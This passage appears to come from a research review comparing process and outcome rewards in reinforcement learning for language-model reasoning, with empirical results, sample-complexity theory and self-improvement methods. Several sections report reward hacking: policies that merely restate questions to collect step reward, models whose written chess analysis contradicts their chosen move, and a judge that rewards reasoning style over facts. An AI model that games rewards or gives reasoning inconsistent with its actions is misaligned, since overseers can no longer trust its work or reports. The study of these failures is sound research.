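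The form of the step reward can matter as much as the decision to use one. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) compared several training methods on Qwen mathematics models. On one model, its own method averaged 43.6% across four test sets, while S-GRPO, which also uses process supervision, averaged 39.1%. The GRPO-VPS solutions were also slightly shorter, averaging 3,355 tokens rather than 3,523, so step rewards do not have to produce longer answers.

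### Why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons:

- General reasoning is hard to divide into fine-grained steps.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model requires an additional pipeline.

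How hard it is to define and check steps depends on the task. Algebra often divides naturally into lines, whereas a long exploratory solution may try an idea, drop it and return to it later. The objection about reward hacking applies equally to ORMs, which *DeepSeek-R1* also rejects for reasoning tasks. The model's success shows that a model can learn to reason well without step rewards, but it doesn't show how much a better PRM would have helped.

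Differences in scale may explain why DeepSeek rejected PRMs after its own researchers had reported a benefit from them. The earlier comparison used a small model and solutions of at most about a thousand tokens, while R1-Zero could write solutions of up to 65,536 tokens by the end of its training. Longer solutions make steps harder to define, and longer training gives the policy more opportunities to exploit an error in the reward.

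Published cases of reward hacking support the concern. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's absolute chance of success, the resulting policies only rephrased the question and never solved it. The prover could still reach the answer after a restatement, so each restatement received a high score. This is an extreme case of the filler problem, and rewarding the change in the prover's chance of success would have given the restatements almost no reward.

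Human labels do not prevent reward hacking either, as the early breakdown in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments showed. Their unsupervised PRM lasted a whole run with the same model, so reward hacking is not inevitable in runs of that length, but it is clearly a recurring problem.

### A process reward that levelled off

*Seeing is Improving* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that process rewards could fall behind later in training even after a good start. Its model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, places text on a background image. The model writes code for a layout, looks at the resulting image, and revises the layout until it accepts the result. The process here is a series of drafts rather than lines of mathematics.

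The outcome reward depends only on the final layout. A learned reward model scores its appearance, and automatic checks measure whether the text is legible and complete. The process reward uses the same scores but gives each draft its own advantage. The first draft gets credit for scoring above the average first draft in its group, and later drafts get credit for improving on the best earlier one. The last round has a separate reward that depends on whether the model finishes with its best layout and how many revisions it makes.

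The two methods performed almost equally for the first 250 training steps. Training on the process reward then levelled off and performance declined somewhat, while training on the outcome reward kept improving the layouts until the end. On the test set, the reward model gave the final layouts an average score of 0.602 after outcome training and 0.524 after process training. Text accuracy in the rendered images was also higher after outcome training, at 0.938 compared with 0.924. Revision raised the reward model's score by 0.060 with outcome training and 0.031 with process training.

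Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking and suggest that the process reward restricted learning on the first draft. Under that reward, the draft earned credit only for its own quality, even if it made a good revision easier. Outcome training rewarded the whole sequence when the final layout was good, so the model could learn to make a first draft that was useful for revision.

However, the process reward may have been badly designed. As printed, the formula for the last round gives a bonus to a poor final layout if the model made few revisions, although the paper describes this part as a penalty. If the training code uses the same sign, it rewarded the model for stopping early with a bad result. Even if the formula is only misprinted, the experiment tests just one complicated set of rewards. The outcome run also relied partly on a learned reward model and kept improving,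 so learned outcome rewards do not always fail quickly.

### Many checks, one reward

Other researchers check individual steps but combine the results into one reward for the whole solution. This gives GRPO more information but doesn't identify which tokens deserve credit. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used this approach with Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tested combining this reward with an ordinary answer check.

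| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 |
| Process only | 63.7 |

Process reward's ten-point advantage over outcome reward is too large to be due to the choice of 1,319 test questions, but each result comes from a single training run. The mixture with 10% process reward did worse than outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, although variation between runs could also explain the worse result.

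The process reward also gave more outside information than the answer check. It compared the solution with intermediate results that a person had written, the last of which is normally the answer itself. Partial credit may have helped too, because it can distinguish a nearly correct solution from a very poor one when all five rollouts in a group are wrong. But comparing steps with one reference can penalise a valid solution that takes another route.

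The written reasoning did not improve along with the accuracy. The abstract reports better step validity and more suitable solution lengths after process training, but the detailed results contradict it. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the reasoning traces were valid after process training, compared with 40% after outcome training. Solution lengths also differed more from the reference, by an average of 6.5 steps instead of 3.6. The mixture with 90% process reward had the highest validity (60%) and was closer to the reference length (3.5 steps). These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they don't support the claim that process reward alone made the reasoning more reliable.

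Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. Their method, verifiable process supervision, greatly improved the written reasoning but barely changed accuracy. They first trained models to write in a fixed format that a program could read. For chess, the model considers several moves and makes claims about each, such as whether it captures a piece, what the best continuation is and how likely it is to win. The program checks these claims against the rules and analysis by Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The program also checks whether the model chooses the move it rated most likely to win.

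The total reward is the sum of the score for these claims and the rewards for the final move and the format. During training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of claim on which the model does worst. For example, the model soon learned to recognise whether a move gives check, and the weight of that kind of claim fell from 14% to 5% within 20 training steps.

The next table compares models after initial imitation training, after further training on outcome reward, and after further training with the additional rewards for claims. Consistency means the final move or answer agrees with the model's written analysis.

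| Model and task | Measure | Imitation only (%) | Outcome reward (%) | Outcome and claim rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | Best move found | 21.2 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| | Consistency | 96.1 | 72.1 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | Best move found | 21.5 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| | Consistency | 97.8 | 31.2 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Correct answer | 44.6 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| | Correct arithmetic claims | 63.8 | 65.8 | 90.5 |
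| | Consistency | 82.1 | 62.1 | 88.9 |

Outcome training more than doubled chess accuracy but made the written analysis less consistent. Afterward, the Llama-based model chose a move that contradicted its own estimates in nearly 70% of positions. Its average error in estimating the chance of winning rose from 0.35 to 0.73, compared with 0.29 when the model was rewarded for its claims. Part of this rise may come from missing estimates, which the evaluation counts as the largest possible error. Estimates don't affect the reward in outcome training, so the model can stop writing them without losing any reward.

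Kim and colleagues trained their models on the same kinds of claim they later measured, so a large improvement on those measures is unsurprising. But three language-model judges also rated the reasoning of models trained with verifiable process supervision higher than that of models trained only on outcomes and without the initial format training. At the same level of accuracy, the judges gave Qwen3-8B's reasoning an average of 3.4 out of 5 with process supervision and 2.6 without it. A human annotator's ratings of 50 traces agreed fairly well with one judge's.

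The two GSM8K studies used models of similar size but reached different conclusions about accuracy. Outcome reward alone took Kim and colleagues' Qwen3-0.6B to 76.0%, with or without the initial format training, but took Palandye and colleagues' older model to only 53.8%. More informative rewards may help most when outcome training is working poorly, but the studies differ in several other ways, so they can't establish this by themselves.

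### When the judge rewards style

Kim and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, in place of the program that checks claims. It scored each chess analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and the policy trained on both these scores and its reward for choosing good moves. GPT-4o-mini was more flexible because it didn't need a fixed format, but it made training take about 25% longer.

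Two other models then scored the reasoning out of 5. GPT-4o gave it an overall score of 2.2 after training with the judge and 3.4 after verifiable process supervision, while Gemini 3 Flash gave it 2.6 and 3.5. The model trained with the judge tended to write in a think-aloud, self-questioning style, and Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini scored this style as careful reasoning without checking the facts.

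In this experiment, rewarding reasoning with GPT-4o-mini, an unreliable judge, produced no better reasoning than training on outcomes alone. GPT-4o gave the outcome-only model's reasoning 2.7, higher than its score for the model trained with GPT-4o-mini. Gemini also gave the outcome-only model 2.7, about the same as the model trained with the judge. A stronger judge might have produced a better reward.

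### Tasks with many actions

The case for step rewards is strongest for agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searching websites, running programs or editing files. Suppose a task takes 50 actions and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If one mistake ruins the result, the model succeeds only 8% of the time, and in 53% of groups of eight rollouts, all eight fail. Even when a rollout succeeds, the final result shows little about which actions mattered. Each action is also a natural step, so DeepSeek's objection about dividing up a solution is weaker for agents.

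*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) defines an action's score as the total reward the agent can expect from that action onward. This is similar to a Monte Carlo label in mathematics, but sampling completions can be much harder in an agent task. A researcher can restart a proof from its fourth line by copying the text, but restarting an agent partway through a task may mean restoring the whole environment, because its earlier actions may have changed files or used up resources.

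Some agent tasks also have no automatic check of the final result, so the paper proposes learning the reward for these tasks from expert demonstrations. In each round, the reward model learns to distinguish the expert's actions from those of all the earlier policies, and the policy then trains against the updated reward. Keeping examples from earlier policies should make it harder for the agent to return to an old way of exploiting the reward. But the reward is based only on the good behaviour shown in the demonstrations, so an original solution may receive a low score.

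*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead trains an implicit PRM by comparing whole attempts at the same task. The PRM rewards each action, and its reference model is the policy that produced the attempts. The PRM learns to give the better attempt a higher total reward across its actions, much as a preference model does in RLHF.

Because the method uses comparisons, it can learn from results that are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. The paper notes that PRIME works only with binary outcome rewards. Comparisons still don't directly show which action caused the better result, so the PRM has to find patterns across many attempts. Long tasks therefore make step rewards potentially more valuable, but they also have more steps at which the PRM can make a mistake that the policy can exploit.

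### The safety argument

Lightman and colleagues also argued for process supervision for safety reasons. It directly rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision can reward any method that produces the right answer. They suggested that this need not reduce performance, since their PRM also selected more correct solutions. But they trained only reward models, so they did not test whether a policy trained on step rewards would reason more soundly. Kim and colleagues' results offer some support for the idea that it would, because rewarding checked claims made those claims more accurate without reducing accuracy on the task.

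Others argue that rewarding visible reasoning makes it weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes hiding the chain of thought from automated graders.

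## Is sparse feedback harder to learn from in principle?

Experiments on step rewards often change the reward model, the data or the algorithm along with the density of feedback. Theorists can hold those other factors fixed and study only how many graded solutions a learner needs.

The number of attempts needed to find a correct solution can be expected to grow exponentially with the solution's length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, with two options at each, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible solutions. If only one is correct and all the others score 0 however close they come, the learner has to try them one by one and will need about half a million attempts on average. If a judge marked every step right or wrong, one attempt would be enough to identify the correct solution, because each wrong step has only one alternative.

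### Recovering step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that this explosion does not happen under certain conditions. They treat a solution as a series of H decisions, where H is the horizon. At each decision the learner is in some state, such as a partly solved equation, and takes an action, such as writing the next line. Each combination of state and action has a reward, and the rewards for a whole solution add up to between 0 and 1. The learner sees every reward under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision.

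Their method starts with a set of candidate reward functions and uses least squares to choose one. For each solution, it adds up the candidate's step rewards, subtracts the observed total and squares the difference. It picks the candidate with the lowest sum of squares. To see why totals can be enough, suppose a two-step problem offers a choice between A and B, then between X and Y:

| | Then X | Then Y |
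|---|---|---|
| **A first** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **B first** | 0.6 | 0.2 |

X adds 0.4 more than Y whichever option came first, and A adds 0.3 more than B. The learner can therefore tell that A followed by X is best, even though the totals don't determine the individual rewards. Adding 0.1 to both A and B and subtracting it from both X and Y would leave every total unchanged. If rewards add up like this over 20 two-way choices, the learner has to estimate only 21 numbers instead of about a million.

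The fitted rewards give an estimate of any policy's value, meaning its average total reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in that estimate is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N).

Here N is the number of graded solutions, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures coverage, explained below. The N that guarantees a given accuracy grows as H³, so solutions twice as long may need eight times as many examples. That is a large increase, but the growth is much slower than if the number doubled with every added step.

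### Coverage

Coverage compares the new policy being evaluated with the data policy, which generated the data. For each state and action, the ratio is how often the new policy would reach that state and take that action, divided by how often the data policy did. C is the largest of these ratios, so a high C means poor coverage. If the new policy often relies on a move that almost never appears in the data, the data provide little evidence about how well the policy will do.

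In the 20-step example, suppose the data policy chooses at random and earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps. A policy that always chooses correctly takes each correct option twice as often as the data policy, so C is 2, but it writes the complete correct solution about a million times as often. Earlier analyses generally relied on the ratio for whole solutions. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for single steps is enough, though this introduces the factor of H³.

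Their proof has to deal with errors that cancel, because a fitted model can overrate one step, underrate another and still get the total right. But when many solutions pass through the same state, their beginnings combine with many different endings, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. A model that predicts totals well must therefore also be fairly accurate about how the beginnings compare with each other and how the endings compare with each other.

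This argument requires that different solutions sometimes reach the same state. When the state is all the text so far, two solutions that differ in one early word never reach the same state afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that token-level coverage then reduces to coverage of whole solutions. In the 20-step example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. The theorem is most useful for language models if the learner can treat differently worded texts as the same state, for example because they have all reached 5x = 6x − 14.

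Coverage of whole solutions can still be good, because a pretrained model doesn't choose its steps at random. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy that wrote only those correct solutions, in the same proportions, would write each one ten times as often. This ratio is 10 whether the solutions have six steps or six hundred, but it rises to a million if the model succeeds once in a million attempts. Length therefore matters partly through its effect on the success rate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started with some ability to solve its training problems, which may help explain how it learned long solutions from answer checks alone.

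The theorem also assumes that the candidates include the true reward function and that the data are independent samples from one fixed policy. To find a good policy, the basic method needs data that cover every policy it might choose, though a more cautious version needs data that cover only the best one. The result extends to preferences between two answers, but the bound then grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards. Widening that range from 1 to 3 multiplies the bound by about 160.

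### Why progress is a safer reward than the chance of success

Jia and colleagues also analyse step rewards estimated from rollouts of a reference policy. They compare Q-functions, which give the expected reward after an action, with advantage functions, which give how much the action changes that expected reward. Soft Monte Carlo labels are an example of the first, and progress rewards are an example of the second.

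Their example of the difference is a solver that chooses between algebra and trial and error, then decides whether to check its work. Algebra succeeds if and only if the solver checks its work. Trial and error succeeds two-thirds of the time with a check and half the time without one. The reference policy chooses algebra and wouldn't check its work after either method.

| Plan | True chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
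|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, check | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Algebra, no check | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Trial and error, check | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Trial and error, no check | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained to maximise the sum of Q-values chooses trial and error, and succeeds only two-thirds of the time. Summing Q-values counts the same prospect of success twice, once when the solver chooses the method and again when it decides whether to check. Summing advantages counts each change in that prospect once, so the total is the plan's true reward minus the reference policy's starting value, which is 0 here. That starting value is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest true reward also has the highest sum of advantages, whatever the reference policy.

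This holds exactly only when the advantages are exact. When they are estimated, the possible loss grows with the horizon, the typical size of the estimation errors and the square root of the coverage ratio. The theorem also doesn't show how quickly a policy will learn, which in practice can depend heavily on the choice of reference policy.

### When the learner collects its own data

Learning from a fixed dataset depends on whether the data covers the good policies, but a model in reinforcement learning has to find good solutions itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using coverability, the best coverage that any one data distribution could give of all the policies under consideration. If coverability is good, then again, outcome feedback is enough and the number of samples grows as H³.

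They also construct a problem in which outcome feedback is exponentially worse, even though solutions have only two steps. Its reward function has d parameters. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs roughly d²/ε² samples to come within ε of the best policy, while one that sees only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Given their positive result, coverability in this problem must be extremely poor.

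Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can also fail. If the reward model is wrong, the learner may keep exploring places where the data don't reveal the error, and in the worst case no number of samples is enough. The paper's algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward function and value estimates together, favouring optimistic combinations that still fit the data.

### Signals that fade with distance

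Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic result about long solutions. The states in this analysis represent what the reasoning has established, regardless of wording. Suppose a sound and a faulty version of step t lead to different mixtures of states. Later steps blur the difference, and the contraction coefficient η is an upper limit on the share of it that survives each one. The measure of difference is the χ²-divergence, a standard one in statistics. If it starts at Δ², a learner that has only the verdicts on final answers needs at least

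(1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

of them to tell the two versions apart, where ε is the sum of the two error rates it will accept. The formula applies once the remaining difference, η^(H−t) × Δ², is at most 1.

The critical horizon is the greatest distance from the end at which a given number of verdicts could be enough. With a million verdicts and Δ² at 0.1, it is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of verdicts adds fewer than seven steps when η is 0.9.

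For example, if a solution is either on track or off track and each step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other, then η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81. Judging a step 20 steps from the end takes about 68 times as many verdicts as judging the last one, and at 50 steps it takes about 38,000 times as many. But an earlier step also has less effect on the final answer. Being on track rather than off track raises the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points at a distance of 20 steps, and by only half a point at 50. A learner scored only on final answers therefore loses little if it can't tell whether such an early step was sound.

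Now suppose that mistakes are permanent and each later step has a 5% chance of introducing one. After a faulty step, the chance of success is zero. After a sound step, it is 36% with 20 steps to go, but only 0.0035% with 200. The early step is decisive here, and learning is hard because successes are so rare, as with the combination lock.

Emadi explains the conflict with Jia and colleagues by saying that coverage gets exponentially worse with length in deep processes. That explanation fits permanent mistakes better than mistakes whose effects fade. In the simplest case for which Emadi proves that signals fade, every state can follow every other with at least some fixed probability. Data from such a process keep visiting every state, so coverage of the states stays bounded however long it runs. The two results are still compatible, because Jia and colleagues ask whether a learner can find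 a policy with nearly the best reward, while Emadi asks whether the learner can judge a particular step, even one that barely affects the reward.

Emadi also argues that additional rollouts from the same starting point are of limited help. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 of them give about as much information as five independent ones. However, separately sampled completions of one fixed partial solution are independent, as Emadi notes, so this limit does not apply to an ordinary Monte Carlo label for that partial solution. It matters more when a learner pools rollouts to draw conclusions about many problems.

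A check partway through helps much more. When η is 0.9, a distance of 100 steps multiplies the minimum number of verdicts by about 38,000, but a check halfway reduces the multiplier to 194. Evenly spaced checks are best if the signal fades equally at every step. Feedback on every step may therefore be unnecessary, although the number of checks still has to grow almost in proportion to length.

Emadi confirmed the fading signal and the critical horizon on artificial chains with known values of η. The language-model experiments on GSM8K tested other predictions, such as the correlation between rollouts, so they do not show how quickly the signal fades in real reasoning.

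### A smaller factor, and how Guo measured it

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims a more modest gap. Training a verifier to judge n-step solutions would take on the order of n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. Guo considers models that reach the same final answers equally often but each have one unusually error-prone step, in different places. Step labels identify that step directly, whereas a learner with only outcome labels has to search for it. The gap should disappear if models with the same answers always reason in the same way.

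The formula gives a ratio of 6.7 for 20-step solutions, and the thesis at one point describes this figure as measured. Its experimental section doesn't report that measurement. It reports a ratio of 4.8 ± 0.3 on MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps and the verifier's target error rate was 15%. The formula gives 5.4 at that length, or 4.1 after a correction for mistakes in the step labels. The measurement is therefore roughly consistent with the formula, but one ratio at one average length can't confirm how the gap grows. A gap of n/3 would also give 4.8. A result about orders of growth also leaves the constant unspecified, so it doesn't predict an exact figure like 6.7.

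The bounds printed in the proof also don't establish the claimed gap. With n steps and T training examples, the upper bound on error with step labels is proportional to n ln(T/n)/T, and the lower bound with outcome labels is proportional to n ln(T)/T. For 20 steps and 100,000 examples, these differ by a factor of only 1.35, so the gap would have to come from the argument about the hidden step. Guo also acknowledges that the bounds are too loose to give a useful estimate of the absolute number of examples a model like Llama-3.1-8B would need.

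Even if the formula is right, it does not contradict Jia and colleagues, who claim only that outcome and process supervision are equivalent up to a factor polynomial in the horizon. When they adapted an existing algorithm to use total rewards instead of step rewards, without capping the total at 1, the number of solutions in its guarantee rose by a factor of H³. They leave open whether an increase that large is necessary. The next table compares these factors with the number of possible solutions to a problem with two options per step.

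| Steps | Guo's n/ln n | H³ | Possible solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 216 | 64 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 8,000 | About 1 million |
| 100 | 21.7 | 1 million | About 10³⁰ |

Good coverage rules out exponential growth, but it can still leave a gap large enough to decide which method is practical. Theorists can treat the middle columns as minor because exponential growth eventually dwarfs them, but a factor of 6.7 means collecting, for example, 67,000 labelled solutions instead of 10,000.

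### What the theorems leave out

Jia and colleagues compare outcome feedback with exact step rewards, but real step labels contain errors. In Guo's analysis, if a share e of the step labels is wrong at random, the advantage of step feedback is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². With 20% of labels wrong, a 6.7-fold advantage falls to 2.4-fold, and with about 31% wrong it disappears. Monte Carlo labels may do worse than this because their errors are systematic.

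Counting examples also leaves out their price. On Guo's figures, step labels for 20-step solutions would save money only if labelling every step of a solution cost less than 6.7 times as much as checking its answer. Emadi does include prices, calculating the budget as the number of solutions times the combined cost of one final check and any intermediate checks. In the 100-step example above, a halfway check would lower the minimum budget even if it cost a hundred times as much as the final check.

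A human step label can also contain information that Jia and colleagues' comparison leaves out. In their framework, process supervision reveals the separate rewards that make up the total. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, every earlier reward is 0, and revealing those zeros adds nothing. A person who marks step 5 as wrong, however, is judging whether the reasoning is sound. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that such labels are redundant for anyone who wants sound reasoning as well as correct answers.

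*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, in which Chen and colleagues set out their theory of shortcuts, gives another reason to check steps, one that doesn't depend on the number of examples. A shortcut may predict the right answer without producing valid steps, so checking the steps can rule it out even when more answer checks would only reinforce it. The argument is informal and assumes that a shortcut can't produce steps good enough to pass. A model could still guess the answer and write a plausible derivation around it, and the check would then depend on how well the judge can recognise such derivations.

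## How does a model train on its own signals?

Self-improvement methods loop through four stages. The model generates solutions to problems, a judge evaluates them, a rule selects which ones to learn from, and an update makes those solutions more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. Uesato and colleagues' expert iteration followed this loop, with an answer check or a reward model as the judge. Yang and colleagues also include obtaining the training data in the loop, because a model can write problems as well as solve them.

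Outside information can enter through the problems or through the judge. A method's name often doesn't show whether it uses outside information, and several well-known kinds of self-improvement depend on an external check. The table starts with the methods that use the most outside information.

| Method | Source of the problems | What judges the solutions | External check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, ReST-EM | Existing dataset | Answer key | Yes |
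| Absolute Zero | The model | Running code | Yes |
| Self-rewarding models | Varies | The model's own grades | No |
| TTRL | Existing dataset | Agreement with the majority answer | No |
| Confidence and entropy rewards | Existing dataset | The model's own probabilities | No |
| R-Zero | A problem-setting model | Agreement with the majority answer | No |

### Self-improvement with an external check

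In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes solutions, sometimes with a hint or the answer in view, and then fine-tunes on the ones that reach the right answer (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, 2026). ReST-EM also trains on solutions selected with answer feedback (*B-OPSD*, 2026).

Zhao and colleagues note that training on the correct solutions amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts at the fraction problem reach the correct answer, 14, the model trains on those two, with equal credit for every token, and learns nothing from the other six. GRPO would also make the six wrong attempts less likely. The model writes all the solutions it trains on, but they are selected using the answer key. STaR's use of outside information is therefore much closer to that of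 training on verifiable rewards than to that of training on a vote.

Absolute Zero needs no existing set of problems. It creates programming tasks automatically and gets the correct answers by running code (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). For example, a model might write a program that doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, then choose 3 and 7 as the input. Running the program gives 20, and a solver that predicts 20 gets the reward. No person wrote the task or the answer, but the answer comes from running the program rather than from the model's own predictions.

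This works because checking can be much easier than solving. In LADDER, which He and colleagues also describe, a model tries to integrate a function, and a program tests its answer numerically at sample points. Existing text can also serve as a check. RPT rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of a document. He and colleagues call all these rewards external, and those that come only from the model's own outputs or probabilities intrinsic.

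### Self-improvement without one

A self-rewarding model grades its own answers and trains to prefer the ones it graded higher. This can work for tasks such as essay writing, which have no final answer to check against a reference. The grades contain no outside information, though the model may grade answers more reliably than it writes them.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses a majority vote in place of the answer key, so solutions that agree with the vote get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. One variant, Co-Reward, also takes a vote on a reworded version of the question. Another, EMPO, groups answers by meaning and rewards each one by its group's share of the total. If six of ten solutions reach 14 and four reach 7, each of the six gets 0.6 and each of the four gets 0.4.

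Other methods reward confidence directly. RENT gives a higher reward when the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, is lower on average over the solution. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.9 earns the same reward whether that token is right or wrong. Self-certainty is similar, but it measures how far the distribution is from giving every token the same probability.

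RLSC uses the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Like the product of a PRM's step scores, it favours short solutions. The average entropy does not, but a model can lower it by adding predictable text. These rewards start from a value for each token, but the standard formulas combine the values into one number per solution.

R-Zero also generates its own problems. One model sets them and another solves them, and the solver is rewarded for matching the majority vote. The problem-setter's reward is highest when the solver's confidence is near 50%, with a penalty for repetition. Problems at this level give the solver plenty to learn from because its attempts rarely all agree. When they do, the advantages are all zero. With eight attempts per group, this happens in 66% of groups if the solver gives the same answer 95% of the time, but in less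 than 1% if two answers are equally common.

However, the vote is least reliable at this point. If the solver splits evenly between two answers, chance decides the majority, and a problem with two popular wrong answers earns the problem-setter the same reward as a good one. Absolute Zero avoids this by running the code to determine which answer is right.

### Sharpening

Training on an intrinsic reward can improve a model even though the reward adds no information that isn't already in the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains as sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability towards the answers it already rates most highly. In their framework, a self-reward is any score that the model can calculate for its own answer, such as its probability or a grade. A fully sharpened model always gives the answer with the highest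 self-reward.

This can improve the output because a good answer may be hard for a model to find but easy for it to evaluate. Suppose a model starts the fraction problem by cross-multiplying 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two ways of continuing, so each of those solutions has a probability of 30%. The other 40% of the time, it starts by substituting and always continues the same way. Greedy decoding takes the more probable first step and produces one of the 30% solutions. Sampling several complete solutions and comparing their probabilities would reveal the 40% one.

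Huang and colleagues call this kind of information hidden knowledge. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every problem. Training on the model's best-rated samples avoids repeating the search at every use, because the sharpened model can give the answer on its first attempt.

One way to sharpen a model is to sample N answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tune on those. Another is to use the RLHF objective with the self-reward in place of the reward model's score. If the self-reward is the logarithm of the answer's original probability, π_ref(y|x), the best policy is

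π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(log π_ref(y|x) / β) = π_ref(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

When β is 1, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the example above, 40%, 30% and 30% become 47%, 26% and 26%. As β approaches zero, the probability of the most probable solution approaches 100%.

This helps only if a model's more probable answers tend to be right. To test that, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt across seven models and six tasks, and kept the most probable one. That answer was often more accurate than the one from greedy decoding. One model's correct solutions to MATH problems were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. They also fine-tuned some of the models on these most probable answers, and the fine-tuned models kept much of the benefit in ordinary use.

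Their theory also shows that coverage matters, here meaning the probability that the original model assigns to its best-rated answers. If that probability is 1%, it takes about 100 samples on average to get one. Fine-tuning on selected samples still requires this much sampling when the samples all come from the original model, but reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes require less.

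### How a vote compounds

He and colleagues derive the effect of a majority-vote reward from the same objective. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let b be the weight of the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each solution's probability by exp(r/b) and then rescales. The reward r is 1 for solutions with the majority answer, so their total weight becomes p e^(1/b). It is 0 for the others, whose weight stays at 1 − p. Dividing by the sum gives the new probability of the majority answer:

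p′ = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p).

The odds p/(1 − p) are therefore multiplied by e^(1/b) at each update. With b at 1, that factor is about 2.72. If the model starts with a majority answer at 60% and one other answer at 40%, three full updates have this effect:

| Full updates | Odds of the majority answer | Majority answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 80% | 20% |
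| 2 | 11.1 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 30.1 | 97% | 3% |

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the majority answer to the fraction problem is 14, which is correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 97%, but if it is 7, accuracy falls from 40% to 3% because the model almost always answers 7.

The updates compound because each one measures the KL penalty from the latest policy. With a fixed reference policy, as in InstructGPT, the best policy would be the same every time and the majority answer would stay at 80%. Each update also leaves the proportions among solutions with the same answer unchanged. If a tenth of the solutions that reach 14 use faulty reasoning, a tenth still will after the third update, so the vote has no direct effect on trace error.

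In practice, each update takes one gradient step instead of solving the objective exactly, so the new probability falls somewhere between p and p′. He et al. give a proof that the majority answer's probability converges to 100% if it rises at every step and the same answer keeps winning the vote. As stated, those conditions aren't quite enough, because a probability can rise forever and still level off below 100%. Their convergence rate, with the remaining probability shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/b) per update, describes updates that solve the objective exactly, near the end of the process.

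The winner can also change early on because each vote uses a limited sample. If the model produces one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the less common answer wins 29% of votes among eight solutions, with ties broken at random, but only about 5% of votes among 64. When the less common answer wins the first vote, training can push the model towards it, which helps if that answer is correct and harms if it is wrong.

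He et al. looked for this pattern by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. In the other three, the greedy answer changed between right and wrong.

The effect on other problems was less predictable. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest-rewarded solution was mostly wrong, then tested it on two problems that it had originally got wrong. It learned to solve both, apparently because becoming more confident in general helped wherever the model already leaned towards the right answer. Two test problems are enough to show that such transfer can happen, but too few to show how often. The formula treats each problem separately, so it doesn't account for this transfer and can't by itself predict how training will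 change a model's overall accuracy.

### Teaching itself from an answer

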